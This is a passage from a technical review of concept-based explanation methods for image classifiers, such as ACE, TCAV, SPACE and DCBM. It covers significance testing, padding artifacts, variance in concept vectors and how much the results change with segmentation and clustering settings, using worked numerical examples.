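Here $\bar{T}$ is the average score, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of runs, for the concept ($C$) and the random control ($R$). Suppose the scores from 30 runs with a wheel cluster have an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and those from 30 control runs have an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Then $t$ is about 7.3, which would almost never occur by chance. If the wheel average were 0.56, $t$ would be about 1.5, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance roughly 15% of the time (a p-value of 0.15).

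The number of runs varies widely between papers. Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 CAVs per concept and compared the scores with the fixed value 0.5 instead of a control group. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained 30, used the same concept examples each time, and accepted a concept if Welch's test gave a p-value below 0.01. *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology* (Sauter, Lodde and colleagues, 2022) applies ACE to networks that classify skin-cancer tissue, using 100 runs per concept and the same 0.01 threshold. It reports standard deviations as well as averages. Ghorbani and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor the threshold behind ACE's original results.

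### Testing 25 clusters at once

ACE can test up to 25 clusters per class. If none of the 25 mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) that at least one passed a significance threshold of 0.05, and a 22% chance at a threshold of 0.01. Sauter and colleagues scored every concept for every class their networks could predict, which multiplies the number of tests by the number of classes.

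The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so testing 25 clusters at an overall level of 0.05 requires each p-value to be below 0.002. Kim and colleagues applied this correction with a divisor of 2, which is far too small for ACE's list.

Bonferroni guards against even one false concept, and it can reject real ones as a result. A user who can tolerate a few mistakes can limit the expected share of false concepts among those accepted. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) borrows this approach from genetics, where researchers screen thousands of genes for a link to a disease. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

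$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ the tolerated share. It accepts that concept and all those before it. With 25 clusters and $q = 0.05$, the limits are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.009 and the rest exceed 0.05, the method accepts three concepts. Bonferroni would accept one.

Neither correction helps if the p-values are wrong, as they can be with TCAV. More runs make the t-test sensitive to tiny differences, so a concept can become significant without becoming more important. For example, if a concept's average score is 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, testing it against 0.5 gives a $t$ of 1.1 after 30 runs but 4.5 after 500, which passes even the Bonferroni threshold.

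Reusing the same segments in every run is a more serious problem. Even forty unrelated segments have an average embedding, and each CAV trained on them points partly towards it. The scores from these CAVs may stay around 0.7 whatever random sets the user draws, while the control scores vary around 0.5. With enough runs, this meaningless set will pass the t-test.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false positive rate of 100% for TCAV's t-test on the concepts it examines. It attributes this to the t-test underestimating the spread of meaningless directions, which do not follow a normal distribution. Its alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "concept" and "random" among the examples, trains a direction on the shuffled labels, and repeats this 500 times. A concept passes only if its result stands out from those 500. The permutation test had a false positive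 rate of 0% on the same concepts.

A rate of 100% on a limited selection of concepts is a good reason to prefer the permutation test for a long list of clusters, though it does not mean that every significant TCAV result is false. A longer list needs more shuffles. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is usually $1/(B+1)$, so 500 shuffles only just reach the 0.002 that 25 clusters require. For the same 25 clusters, an overall level of 0.01 would need at least 2,499 shuffles.

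### Padded segments against whole images

ACE pads and enlarges the concept's segments but uses complete images for the random set. Posada-Moreno and colleagues consider this comparison flawed, because a classifier that separates the two groups may rely on the grey padding or the blur from enlargement. The CAV would then encode how ACE prepared the segments as well as what they show.

The problem is easiest to see with the difference of means, a simple kind of CAV that subtracts the average embedding of the random set from that of the concept. Let $m$ be the average embedding of ordinary images, $c$ the shift that the concept causes and $p$ the shift that padding and enlargement cause, and assume that the shifts simply add up. With whole images as the random set, the CAV points along

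$$(m + c + p) - m = c + p$$

If the program prepares the random set in the same way, the direction is

$$(m + c + p) - (m + p) = c$$

Suppose a layer has two activations, the concept shifts them by (1, 0), the preparation shifts them by (0, 3), and the gradient of the class score is (2, −1). The sensitivity is positive along the concept's shift alone (2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2) but negative along the combined shift (1, 3) (2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1). Scaling the CAV to unit length doesn't change either sign. A concept that supports the class is therefore scored as counting against it. All 25 clusters share the same padding, so the error can push all their scores in the same direction.

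The significance test doesn't detect this. Its control runs compare whole images with whole images, so they contain no padding effect. A CAV that encodes only grey borders could have a stable score far from 0.5 and pass the test.

### The concrete-crack experiment

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested ACE and their own method, SPACE, on a task with a known answer, detecting cracks in concrete. The dataset contains 20,000 photographs of cracked concrete and 20,000 of intact concrete, and the photographs have no other significant features. A VGG-16 network trained on it classified 99.9% of the test images correctly, so it had almost certainly learned to detect cracks.

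In two example runs, SPACE produced a single concept each time, which showed cracks and scored 1.0. Three example runs of ACE divided each image into 15, 50 or 200 superpixels. About 80% of the ACE concepts showed plain concrete and 20% showed cracks. Over 48% of all ACE concepts scored 0.0, about 70% scored below 0.1, and none scored above 0.61. Most of the ACE concepts that showed cracks scored close to 0. In the run with 200 superpixels, the top concepts contained no cracks.

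Many of the low scores are reasonable, since plain concrete should count against the class "cracked". The scores of the crack concepts are the real failure because, taken at face value, they mean that moving an image towards "crack" makes the network less likely to classify it as cracked.

Both methods used the dense layer just before the output, which probably made the scores more extreme. If only a linear step separates a layer from the class scores, the gradient is the same for every image, so either all the images have a positive sensitivity or none do. Each run then scores exactly 1 or 0, and an average of 0.61 means that about 61% of the CAVs pointed in a direction that raises the class score. At other layers, a score of 0 can also mean that the concept has no effect, because TCAV counts a sensitivity of zero in the same way as a negative one, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026)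 point out in *α-TCAV*. Looking at the sensitivities themselves shows which explanation is correct.

The results fit the padding explanation but don't establish it. Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame the combination of how SLIC cut the segments, the padding, and the interpolation that enlarged the segments. SPACE also selected its patches with a saliency map and replaced k-means with OPTICS. The two methods differ in all these ways in the tests on metal nuts and castings too.

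The random sets differed in content as well as in preparation. SPACE draws them from the other classes, here only intact concrete. Its CAV therefore separated cracked patches from intact ones, which is almost the task the network had learned, so a score of 1.0 is unsurprising. ACE draws complete images from the dataset. If they came from both classes, about half of them showed cracks, which would weaken any CAV for cracks. Isolating the effect of the padding would require running ACE twice with the same clusters, once with whole random images and once with random segments padded and enlarged like the concept's segments.

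Even without that experiment, it makes sense to prepare both groups alike. SPACE crops random squares of the same size as its patches and tiles them in the same way. For ACE, this would mean running SLIC on random images, choosing segments with a similar range of sizes to those in the cluster, filling their surroundings with the same baseline colour, and enlarging them by the same method. Matching the sizes also keeps the blur from enlargement similar.

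A user who already has results from whole images can check them with little extra work by treating padded random segments as a concept, scoring them against whole images, and repeating this with several different sets. If the scores are consistently far from 0.5, the preparation alone shifts the class score, and the scores of the real clusters need to be recomputed.

### How much the choice of random images matters

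Wenkmann and Garreau prove how a CAV settles down as the random set grows. They hold the concept examples fixed, draw $N$ random examples and train a logistic regression to separate the two groups. Under mild conditions, the resulting CAV $v_N$ approaches a limit $v_\infty$, and for large $N$ the remaining error is approximately normal:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The total variance of the CAV, summed over its entries, therefore falls roughly as $1/N$. The variance of any one image's sensitivity falls at the same rate, because the sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV and a fixed gradient.

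They checked this on images, tables, text and combined image-text models. For ResNet-50, they trained 50 CAVs for each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, using concepts such as "striped" and "dotted". In one middle layer, the curve they fitted for logistic regression falls from about 0.87 at 10 random images to 0.13 at 300, a factor of about 7. An exact $1/N$ rule would give a factor of 30. The difference of means comes closer, falling from about 0.73 to 0.035, a factor of about 21.

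The TCAV score doesn't necessarily settle in the same way. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip whether such an image counts towards the score, and a more accurate CAV doesn't prevent this if the true sensitivity is exactly zero. All the images share one CAV, so borderline images can also flip together. In the same layer, the fitted standard deviation of the score falls only from about 0.07 with 10 random images to 0.04 with 300.

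Averaging over runs does reduce this variation. With $s$ independent runs, the variance of the average falls as $1/s$, so 25 runs would bring a standard deviation of 0.04 down to 0.008. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore give different advice for different uses:

- To obtain a stable CAV, for example to steer a model's activations or remove a bias, use as many random examples per CAV as the budget allows. They recommend the difference of means, which earlier work found to be about 46 times faster than logistic regression.
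- To obtain a stable TCAV score, divide the random examples among several runs of modest size and average the scores.

They add that the best numbers depend on the network, the layer and the implementation, so a user should recalibrate them for each new setup.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the second recommendation. Splitting a fixed supply of examples among several CAVs makes each CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose an image's true sensitivity lies two standard deviations above zero, so that a CAV trained on all the examples gives it a positive sensitivity 98% of the time. If the user instead trains 16 CAVs, each on a sixteenth of the examples, the standard deviation is four times as large, and each CAV gives the image a positive sensitivity only 69% of the time.

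They propose training one CAV on everything and replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. For image $i$, they divide the sensitivity $S_i$ by $\tau_i$, the standard deviation that comes from uncertainty about the CAV. The score is then

$$\frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An image with a ratio of 3 still counts almost fully, at 0.999. If a ratio changes from 0.1 to −0.1 when the user repeats the analysis, ordinary TCAV changes that image's vote from 1 to 0, but the gradual vote changes only from 0.54 to 0.46. A second version, which matches the average of the multi-run score, has no larger variance than multi-run TCAV under their model, which assumes that errors in the CAV follow a normal distribution.

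The disagreement matters less for ACE because random images are plentiful. A user can train every CAV on all 40 segments and a fresh, fairly large random set, without dividing scarce data between runs. Averaging over runs is then a sensible default because existing TCAV code supports it. The gradual score is attractive for concepts that score near 0.5, where the usual score is least stable.

### When the concept examples change too

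The $1/N$ result applies to a fixed set of concept examples, such as 50 pictures of stripes that a person has collected. In ACE, the examples come from an earlier random process. A new sample of discovery images or new starting centres for k-means can change which segments end up in the wheel cluster, and more random images can't remove this variation. If $D$ stands for the concept dataset, the total variance of the CAV has two parts:

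$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid D]\big)$$

The first part comes from the random sets and shrinks as they get larger, while the second comes from changes in the concept dataset and stays the same. If the first part is $8/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, and the second is 0.5, the total is 1.3 with 10 random images, 0.58 with 100, and 0.508 with 1,000. Beyond 100 or so, extra images barely reduce the total. A user who varied only the random sets would still see the CAV become steadily more stable, because the concept dataset would stay fixed.

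Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept examples as random, which is closer to ACE's situation. But they assume the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whereas ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to a cluster centre that can move. SPACE draws a new sample of each cluster's segments for every run, which captures some of the variation within a cluster but not changes in the clustering. To measure the full effect on the scores, the user has to repeat the procedure from the choice of discovery images onwards, match the clusters across runs, and compare their scores.

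Earlier studies found that CAVs also depend on decisions that users rarely vary, such as the source of the examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained nearly perpendicular CAVs for the same concepts from two labelled collections. ACE does not need a labelled collection, but a wheel CAV built from pictures of police vans may still differ from one built from pictures of bicycles, so a wheel CAV's score applies to the wheels in the discovery images.

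Wenkmann and Garreau also summarise three findings by Nicolson and colleagues: CAVs for the same concept are inconsistent across layers, CAVs for related concepts overlap, and a CAV can depend on where in the image the concept appears. Because CAVs are inconsistent across layers, a score from one layer doesn't describe the whole network. Scoring 25 clusters at three layers gives more information about the network, but it requires 75 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0007.

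Dependence on position is especially a problem for ACE because it enlarges each segment to fill the input. In a flattened embedding, an enlarged wheel activates positions across the entire grid, while the wheels in a photograph of a van occupy two small areas near the bottom. The CAV therefore represents adding "wheel" activations nearly everywhere, including in the sky. Averaging each channel over all positions before training the CAV would remove this mismatch, but it would also hide any real reliance on position.

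### Contributions that add up to the class score

MCD and HU-MCD score concepts without CAVs or random sets. Vielhaben and colleagues split an image's embedding into one part for each concept's subspace and a remainder perpendicular to all of these subspaces. The subspaces need not be perpendicular to one another.

At the network's last hidden layer, let $\phi$ be the embedding after averaging over positions, $w$ the weights for the class and $b$ a constant called the bias. With $n_c$ concepts, the class score is

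$$\phi \cdot w + b = \sum_{l=1}^{n_c} \phi^l \cdot w + \phi^{\perp} \cdot w + b$$

where $\phi^l$ is concept $l$'s part of the embedding and $\phi^{\perp}$ is the remainder. Each product $\phi^l \cdot w$ is that concept's relevance for the image.

Suppose the embedding of a police van is (3, 2, 1), the weights are (2, 1, −1) and the bias is 0.5. The wheel concept has the direction (1, 0, 0) and the livery concept, for the van's markings, has (1, 1, 0). The only way to build the embedding from these directions and a perpendicular remainder is the following:

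| Part | Share of the embedding | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0, 0) | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Livery | (2, 2, 0) | 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 | 6 |
| Remainder | (0, 0, 1) | 1 × (−1) | −1 |
| Bias | none | none | 0.5 |
| Class score | (3, 2, 1) | 2 + 6 − 1 + 0.5 | 7.5 |

The livery contributes three times as much as the wheel, but TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1 at this layer, because a small move in either concept's direction raises the class score for every image. In a real example from Vielhaben and colleagues, a concept that covered windows and livery was the main reason a ResNet-50 recognised a police van. Only the remainder, which was mostly background, counted against the class.

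The contributions always add up exactly, even for meaningless concepts, because the remainder takes whatever is left over. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measure completeness, the share of the class's weight vector that the concepts cover:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

In the example, the weights outside the two concepts are (0, 0, −1), so $\eta$ is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Vielhaben and colleagues chose the number of concepts in their experiments so that $\eta$ reached 0.5, which leaves half of the squared length of the weights in the remainder. $\eta$ also rises as the subspaces gain dimensions. In a layer with 2,048 channels, a random subspace of 1,024 dimensions would reach 0.5 on average, so a completeness score is informative only if the reader also knows the number of dimensions used.

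Each contribution also depends on which other concepts are in the list. If the livery concept is missing from the example, the wheel's share of the embedding becomes (3, 0, 0) and its contribution rises from 2 to 6. The remainder contributes 1, and the total is still 7.5. The wheel's contribution now includes most of the livery's because the two directions overlap. A large contribution from a concept whose direction is close to others therefore calls for caution, and a user can check whether it stays large when the list changes.

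Grobrügge and colleagues apply the same calculation to SAM segments in HU-MCD. When the network processes one masked segment, the contributions add up to that segment's class score. The segments' scores need not add up to the score of the whole photograph, because the network's earlier layers are nonlinear and combine information from neighbouring regions.

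## How much explanations change with the segmentation and clustering settings

Changing the segmentation or clustering settings changes the concept dataset, which can change the explanation. If someone runs ACE twice on a police van classifier, first with 15 superpixels per image and then with 50, the first run may produce a cluster of roof lights and the second may not. Both runs may produce one but with different examples, such as whole light bars in the first and close-ups of blue lamps in the second. Or both may produce clusters of lights and wheels but rank them in opposite orders. TCAV scores can also vary when the concept dataset stays the same, because each CAV depends on its random set.

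Changing the segmentation or clustering settings can remove a concept, change the examples in its cluster, or change its rank, and these changes do not matter equally. If a concept disappears, a reader may conclude that the classifier ignores it. New examples may only change the name a reader gives the cluster, and a swap in rank between concepts that score 0.84 and 0.86 means little. Most published comparisons report a single total, such as the number of sensible concepts or the accuracy of a classifier built on them, which doesn't show which kind of change occurred.

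### ACE with five segment settings

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested ACE with 15, 50, 80 and 200 superpixels per image, and with the original method, which merges the segments from runs of 15, 50 and 80. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 ten times each on every dataset, using a different random seed each time. They kept K at 25, the compactness at 20 and the grey padding at 128. They also added a PCA step, which ACE lacks, to reduce the embeddings to 30 dimensions before k-means.

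Each dataset has a class with a known visual cue: cracks in concrete, coloured marks on metal nuts, or red marks on leather. The researchers looked at the examples of every concept with more than three segments and counted the concept as aligned if it showed the cue. The table gives the average number of aligned concepts per run, followed by their share of all concepts found. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value across the three architectures.

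| Superpixels per image | Concrete cracks | Metal nuts | Leather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4.1–10.4 (24–79%) | 0.1–0.6 (2–15%) | 0.1–0.5 (3–15%) |
| 50 | 4.9–11.4 (33–78%) | 1.2–1.7 (12–16%) | 0.2–0.5 (2–4%) |
| 80 | 4.0–9.8 (29–60%) | 1.7–2.0 (12–15%) | 0–0.6 (0–4%) |
| 200 | 2.6–4.2 (14–23%) | 1.5–4.0 (12–20%) | 0–0.2 (0–1%) |
| 15, 50 and 80 merged | 6.3–12.4 (45–83%) | 2.4–3.8 (23–37%) | 0.9–1.1 (9–11%) |

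No single superpixel size worked best everywhere. On concrete, where a crack can cross the whole picture, 200 superpixels gave the lowest share of aligned concepts, probably because most of the small pieces contained only plain concrete. On metal nuts, 15 superpixels gave the fewest aligned concepts. DenseNet-121 averaged 0.1 per run at that setting, or one across all ten runs, so at least nine runs produced none. On leather at 200 superpixels, two of the three architectures produced no aligned concept in any run. The paper suggests that when ACE enlarges these small pieces, their outlines become a common factor in the clustering.

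Merging the three sizes gave the highest share of aligned concepts in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and architecture. This is good evidence for ACE's use of several sizes, but the method still isn't reliable, since about 90% of the concepts on leather didn't show the mark. According to the paper's main text, about half of the concepts from merged segments on metal nuts were aligned, but its detailed results show only 23% to 37%.

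The network mattered as much as the segment count. On concrete with 15 superpixels, 79% of the concepts were aligned for VGG-16 and 24% for DenseNet-121. SLIC doesn't use the network, so it segmented the images the same way for both, and the difference must come from the embeddings and how k-means clustered them. A segment count that suits one classifier may therefore fail on another trained on the same images.

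These averages do not measure how much ACE changes when a user reruns it on the same network, because the ten seeds produced ten different trained networks. Any variation therefore combines differences between networks with differences between runs of k-means. An average of 1.7 aligned concepts could also come from two concepts in most runs or many in a few runs.

The paper's own method, SPACE, was also sensitive to patch size. When it cut images of metal nuts into a 5 by 5 grid, every concept it found was aligned for all three architectures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the share of aligned concepts fell to between 43% and 70%.

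### Red marks and pinholes

Posada-Moreno and colleagues also describe individual runs of ACE on the class of marked nuts, which has only 22 pictures. The network classified the whole test set correctly. ACE found high-scoring concepts with the red marks when it used 15 or 200 superpixels. With 50, it found no concept that contained them, and its top concepts showed pieces of bare metal. Someone who used only that setting could have concluded that the network was ignoring the marks that define the class.

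The ten-seed averages show the opposite pattern, with more aligned concepts at 50 superpixels than at 15. The individual runs also differed in other settings, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the marks to be missed. The run with 15 superpixels used a K of 10, and the other two used 25. Compactness was 300 in the run with 200 superpixels and 60 in the other two. The runs do show that a single explanation can miss the defining feature of a class, but three explanations are too few to reveal a trend.

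There were 139 pictures of sound metal castings from a factory and 141 of defective ones. Most of the labelled defects were pinholes. SPACE found concepts showing pinholes, a yellow line along an edge, and letters on the back of the part. Its concepts scored between 0.71 and 1.0, apart from one per run that failed the significance test. ACE with 15 superpixels gave high scores to large pieces that contained the yellow line. With 50 or 200, it mostly returned background and plain metal, which scored low. No ACE run isolated the pinholes, and Posada-Moreno and colleagues conclude that ACE made the network wrongly appear to rely only on the yellow lines.

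They then asked an expert about the lines and letters, and learned that the defective parts had come from a different mould. It had left slightly different shapes and letters, so the network could tell the classes apart without finding a defect. ACE's coarsest run had pointed to part of this problem. The difference in moulds also weakens the case against ACE, because a network could classify every casting correctly without using pinholes. The evidence that this network did use them is SPACE's own score for pinholes. A more direct test would be to paint over the pinholes and check whether the predictions change.

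If SPACE is right, the castings also show that agreement between runs can be misleading. All three ACE runs left out the pinholes, perhaps because they all cut along colour edges and enlarged the pieces. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, noticed that segmentation had a similar influence on CONE-SHAP, another method that can use SLIC. Its explanations looked more like a map of superpixels than the network's internal representation, and the dogs were not visible in the map for one picture of two dogs.

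The people who judged the concepts by eye had also designed the rival method. They argue that a crack is easy to recognise, and they had masks marking the defects in the nuts, so large errors in the counts are unlikely. A more basic limit is that alignment compares a concept with the task rather than with what the network has learned. A yellow-line concept on the castings would count as misaligned even though it correctly showed what the network had learned.

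### Swapping the parts of DCBM

The broadest set of comparisons comes from DCBM, the method in which Prasse and colleagues train a new classifier on cluster centres. For an image with CLIP embedding $f(x)$, the activation of concept $j$ depends on how far the embedding extends in the direction of the cluster's centre $c_j$:

$$a_j(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_j}{\lVert c_j \rVert^2}$$

The class score is a weighted sum of these activations, $\sum_j \omega_j\, a_j(x)$. Training penalises the absolute size of the weights $\omega_j$, which favours explanations with few concepts.

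Prasse and colleagues varied the components on ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes), ImageWoof (ten dog breeds) and a dataset of 200 bird species. The table shows the accuracy with CLIP's ResNet-50, the weakest of the three CLIP networks they tried. K is 1,024 unless the row lists another value.

| What changed | ImageNette | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Segmenter: SAM to Mask R-CNN | 98.5% to 98.7% | 57.6% to 65.5% |
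| K with SAM: 128 to 1,024 | 97.7% to 98.5% | 37.4% to 57.6% |
| K with Mask R-CNN: 128 to 1,024 | 98.4% to 98.7% | 55.0% to 65.5% |
| Clustering with Mask R-CNN: hierarchical to k-means | 98.7% to 98.7% | 65.4% to 65.5% |
| Cluster centre with SAM: mean to median | 98.4% to 98.5% | 48.6% to 57.6% |
| Background with SAM 2: removed to kept | 98.7% to 98.8% | 59.9% to 61.4% |
| Detection threshold with Grounding DINO and standard part names: 0.35 to 0.25 | 98.5% to 98.5% | 59.6% to 59.4% |

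Almost any settings work on the easy classes. The segmenter, the number of clusters (K) and the type of cluster centre all make a large difference on the harder task of telling 200 bird species apart. A stronger network reduces this difference. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, the SAM segmenter reached 80.0% on birds and Mask R-CNN reached 83.3%.

How much the choice of segmenter matters also depends on K, the number of clusters. On birds, Mask R-CNN led SAM by about 17.5 percentage points with 128 clusters, but by about 6.5 with 2,048. SAM returns regions from the whole scene, while Mask R-CNN concentrates on objects. With a small K, many of SAM's clusters may therefore be of leaves and sky, leaving fewer for the birds.

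With a list of Grounding DINO search terms taken from a set of scene attributes, lowering the detection threshold from 0.35 to 0.25 raised the accuracy on dog breeds from 83.0% to 90.9%, but most of that gain came from using more clusters (a larger K). At the higher threshold, there are no dog results beyond 128 clusters, presumably because the detector found too few regions to fill more. With 128 clusters, the accuracy was 83.0% at the higher threshold and 84.8% at the lower one.

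Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The text that introduces the background comparison gives K as 128, but the results match those reported elsewhere in the paper for K = 1,024. DETR's accuracy on birds with ResNet-50 appears as 61.2%, 64.3% or 65.2% in different tables for what should be the same configuration. Removing the background gave 64.2%, so it either raised accuracy by three points, barely changed it or lowered it by one point, depending on which figure is correct.

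The comparison of clustering algorithms has a similar problem. For Grounding DINO with animal attributes and the low threshold, it lists 65.4% for k-means on birds and 57.8% for hierarchical clustering. The table of K values gives 57.8% for the same k-means setting, and the higher figure looks copied from the Mask R-CNN row. SAM's hierarchical result, 61.15%, is identical to SAM 2's and may also have been copied. In the other ten comparisons on birds with ResNet-50, the two algorithms differ by at most 0.6 points. DBSCAN and a hierarchical variant of it needed so much tuning that Prasse and colleagues left them for later work.

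Replacing the 50 random images per class with another 50 changed DCBM's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.4% to 77.5%, and using both sets together gave 77.1%. The choice of random images that supply the concepts therefore hardly affects accuracy.

### Why steady accuracy can hide different concepts

DCBM's accuracy is a poor indicator of whether its concepts stayed the same. Each activation is linear in the image's embedding, and the class score is a weighted sum of activations, so the score is also a linear function of the embedding. Two different sets of cluster centres can produce exactly the same function.

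Suppose an embedding has two numbers, $(x, y)$, and the best scoring rule for a class is $3x + y$. One set of concepts has the centres (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their activations are $x$ and $y$, and the weights 3 and 1 give the rule. Another set has the centres (1, 1) and (1, −1), with activations $(x + y)/2$ and $(x - y)/2$. Here the weights 4 and 2 give the same rule. For the embedding (2, 1), the first set gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and the second gives 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 7. The two classifiers agree on every image, but their explanations use different concepts.

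The same can happen at full size. CLIP's ResNet-50 produces embeddings of 1,024 numbers, so 1,024 or more centres can span the space if they point in enough different directions. Weights on the centres can then express any linear rule, whatever the clusters show. The penalty on the weights favours some concept sets over others, but several sets can still do equally well. With a small K, the centres can't span the space, which probably explains part of the poor accuracy on birds with 128 clusters.

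In an example from Prasse and colleagues, versions of DCBM built with SAM 2, Mask R-CNN and Grounding DINO all correctly classified the same bathroom photograph as "shower", but their top concepts differed. One top concept in the Mask R-CNN version looked like a shower, while one in the Grounding DINO version looked like a door, although CLIP matched it closely to the word "shower" too. Prasse and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of segmenter strongly affects the interpretation but barely affects accuracy.

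Deliberately removing concepts had a similar result. The bird classifier had 81.8% accuracy with all its concepts. When the researchers deleted every concept close to the word "stone" and retrained it, its accuracy stayed the same. Deleting the concepts close to "gull" raised accuracy by 0.4 points. In both cases, the explanation for a picture of a gull no longer included the deleted concepts.

Accuracy can also change while the clusters stay the same. With SAM, switching between the mean and the median to summarise each cluster changed accuracy on birds by nine points, although a reader would see the same regions either way. A user of ACE therefore can't tell from these accuracies whether the concepts are stable.

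For the clusters themselves, Prasse and colleagues used normalised mutual information (NMI), which compares two ways of grouping the same regions. One common version is

$$\mathrm{NMI}(U, V) = \frac{2\, I(U; V)}{H(U) + H(V)}$$

$I(U; V)$ measures how much knowing a region's cluster in grouping $U$ helps predict its cluster in grouping $V$, and $H$ measures how evenly a grouping spreads the regions over its clusters. The result is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. Cluster names don't affect the result, so "cluster 3" in one run can correspond to "cluster 17" in another.

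On birds, the groupings from the two CLIP transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, agreed more with each other than with the grouping from ResNet-50. Shortening the embeddings to 100 numbers with PCA left the groupings broadly similar. Agreement also rose as K increased from 128 to 2,048, which Prasse and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger K captures more meaningful distinctions. But NMI, the measure of agreement, tends to rise with K even for random groupings. When every region has its own cluster, NMI is always 1. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it is the better choice when K varies.

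These comparisons changed the CLIP network or the PCA step, not the segmenter or the random seed. NMI can't compare segmenters directly because it needs the same regions in both groupings. DCBM's tables cover combinations of segmenter and K, but only report accuracy. None of the studies cited here varies segmenter, K and seed together for an ACE-type explanation and compares the resulting concepts.

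### Common concepts recur and rare ones often do not

Some evidence on repeated runs comes from methods that find concepts without clustering segments. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five sparse autoencoders on the same embeddings from SigLIP2, a model that matches images with text, and changed only the random seed. Each autoencoder learned 4,096 concepts, represented as directions in the embedding space.

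To compare two runs, they paired the concepts one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible. If $v_i$ are the directions from one run, $v'_i$ those from the other and $\pi$ a one-to-one pairing, the stability is in effect

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \cos\big(v_i,\, v'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

The Hungarian algorithm is the standard way to find the best pairing without trying every possibility. The stability of all 4,096 concepts, averaged over pairs of runs, was only 0.16. Papadimitriou and colleagues then compared only the 512 concepts from each run with the highest average activation over the dataset. Their stability was 0.92, and they accounted for about 99% of the total activation.

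The strong concepts, such as "red" and "two women", also recurred when the ratio of image to text embeddings in the training data varied from 5:1 to 1:5. Many weak concepts, such as "yaks", still made sense but often did not recur in a new run, so failure to recur is weak evidence that a concept is meaningless.

A similar pattern appears in work on detecting the photographs, replayed videos and masks used to fool face recognition. In *CPG-PAD*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut video frames into square patches and used a form of matrix factorisation on CLIP's activations to find 15 concepts for real faces and 15 for fake ones. Across four datasets, they compared runs that sampled one, two or three frames from each video. When they matched concepts one-to-one between runs, the average cosine similarity was 0.97 for the top 5 concepts, 0.94 for the top 10 and 0.84 for all 15, against 0.055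 for a random baseline.

The paper doesn't make clear whether "top" means the most important concepts or the best-matched ones. If it means the best-matched, the decline from 0.97 to 0.84 follows from the sorting. The runs also used three random seeds each, but the seeds could not change the result because the factorisation always began from the same starting point. The high overall figure still shows that modest changes in the image sample left most concepts recognisable.

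ACE may behave in the same way, finding wheels and asphalt in almost every run and unusual features in only some. But the autoencoder result ranks concepts by how strongly they occur in the data, not by their effect on a class score. Asphalt can appear in almost every run without affecting the score, while some runs miss a rare watermark that determines it. ACE also filters out rare clusters before anyone sees them, so a high match rate among the remaining concepts is no evidence about the discarded ones.

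### Testing your own explanation

A user can measure these changes for a particular classifier without knowing the correct explanation. In *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023), Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues list three choices on which concept extraction depends: how to represent images inside the network, how to identify the concepts, and how to score them. ACE adds the choice of segmentation. The test changes these one at a time:

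1. Run the full procedure once as a baseline. Save the pixels and cluster of every segment, as well as the centre and score of every cluster.
2. Repeat the clustering several times with new starting centres and no other change. The differences between these runs show how much variation to expect from chance alone.
3. Change one setting, such as the segmenter, the number of superpixels, the compactness, K, the baseline colour or the layer. Run each new setting with several seeds too.
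4. Match the concepts in each run with those in the baseline.
5. Report the share of baseline concepts that have a match, how far their examples agree, and the rank correlation of their scores.

Clustering takes little compute once the embeddings exist, so K and the starting centres are good settings to vary first. Changing the segmenter takes longer because the network has to process new segments.

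**Matching by pixels.** Let $A_x$ be the pixels in image $x$ that belong to concept $A$ in the baseline, and $B_x$ those that belong to concept $B$ in the new run. Their overlap across all the discovery images is

$$O(A, B) = \frac{\sum_x |A_x \cap B_x|}{\sum_x |A_x \cup B_x|}$$

An overlap above 0.5 is a reasonable threshold for a match. If the clusters within each run don't share pixels, no concept can have two matches above 0.5, since each would have to cover more than half of it. ACE's clusters can share pixels because it segments each image at three sizes, so every pixel belongs to three segments. The Hungarian algorithm can then choose the pairs. It is better to calculate the overlap from all the segments in a cluster, before ACE keeps only the 40 nearest to the centre.

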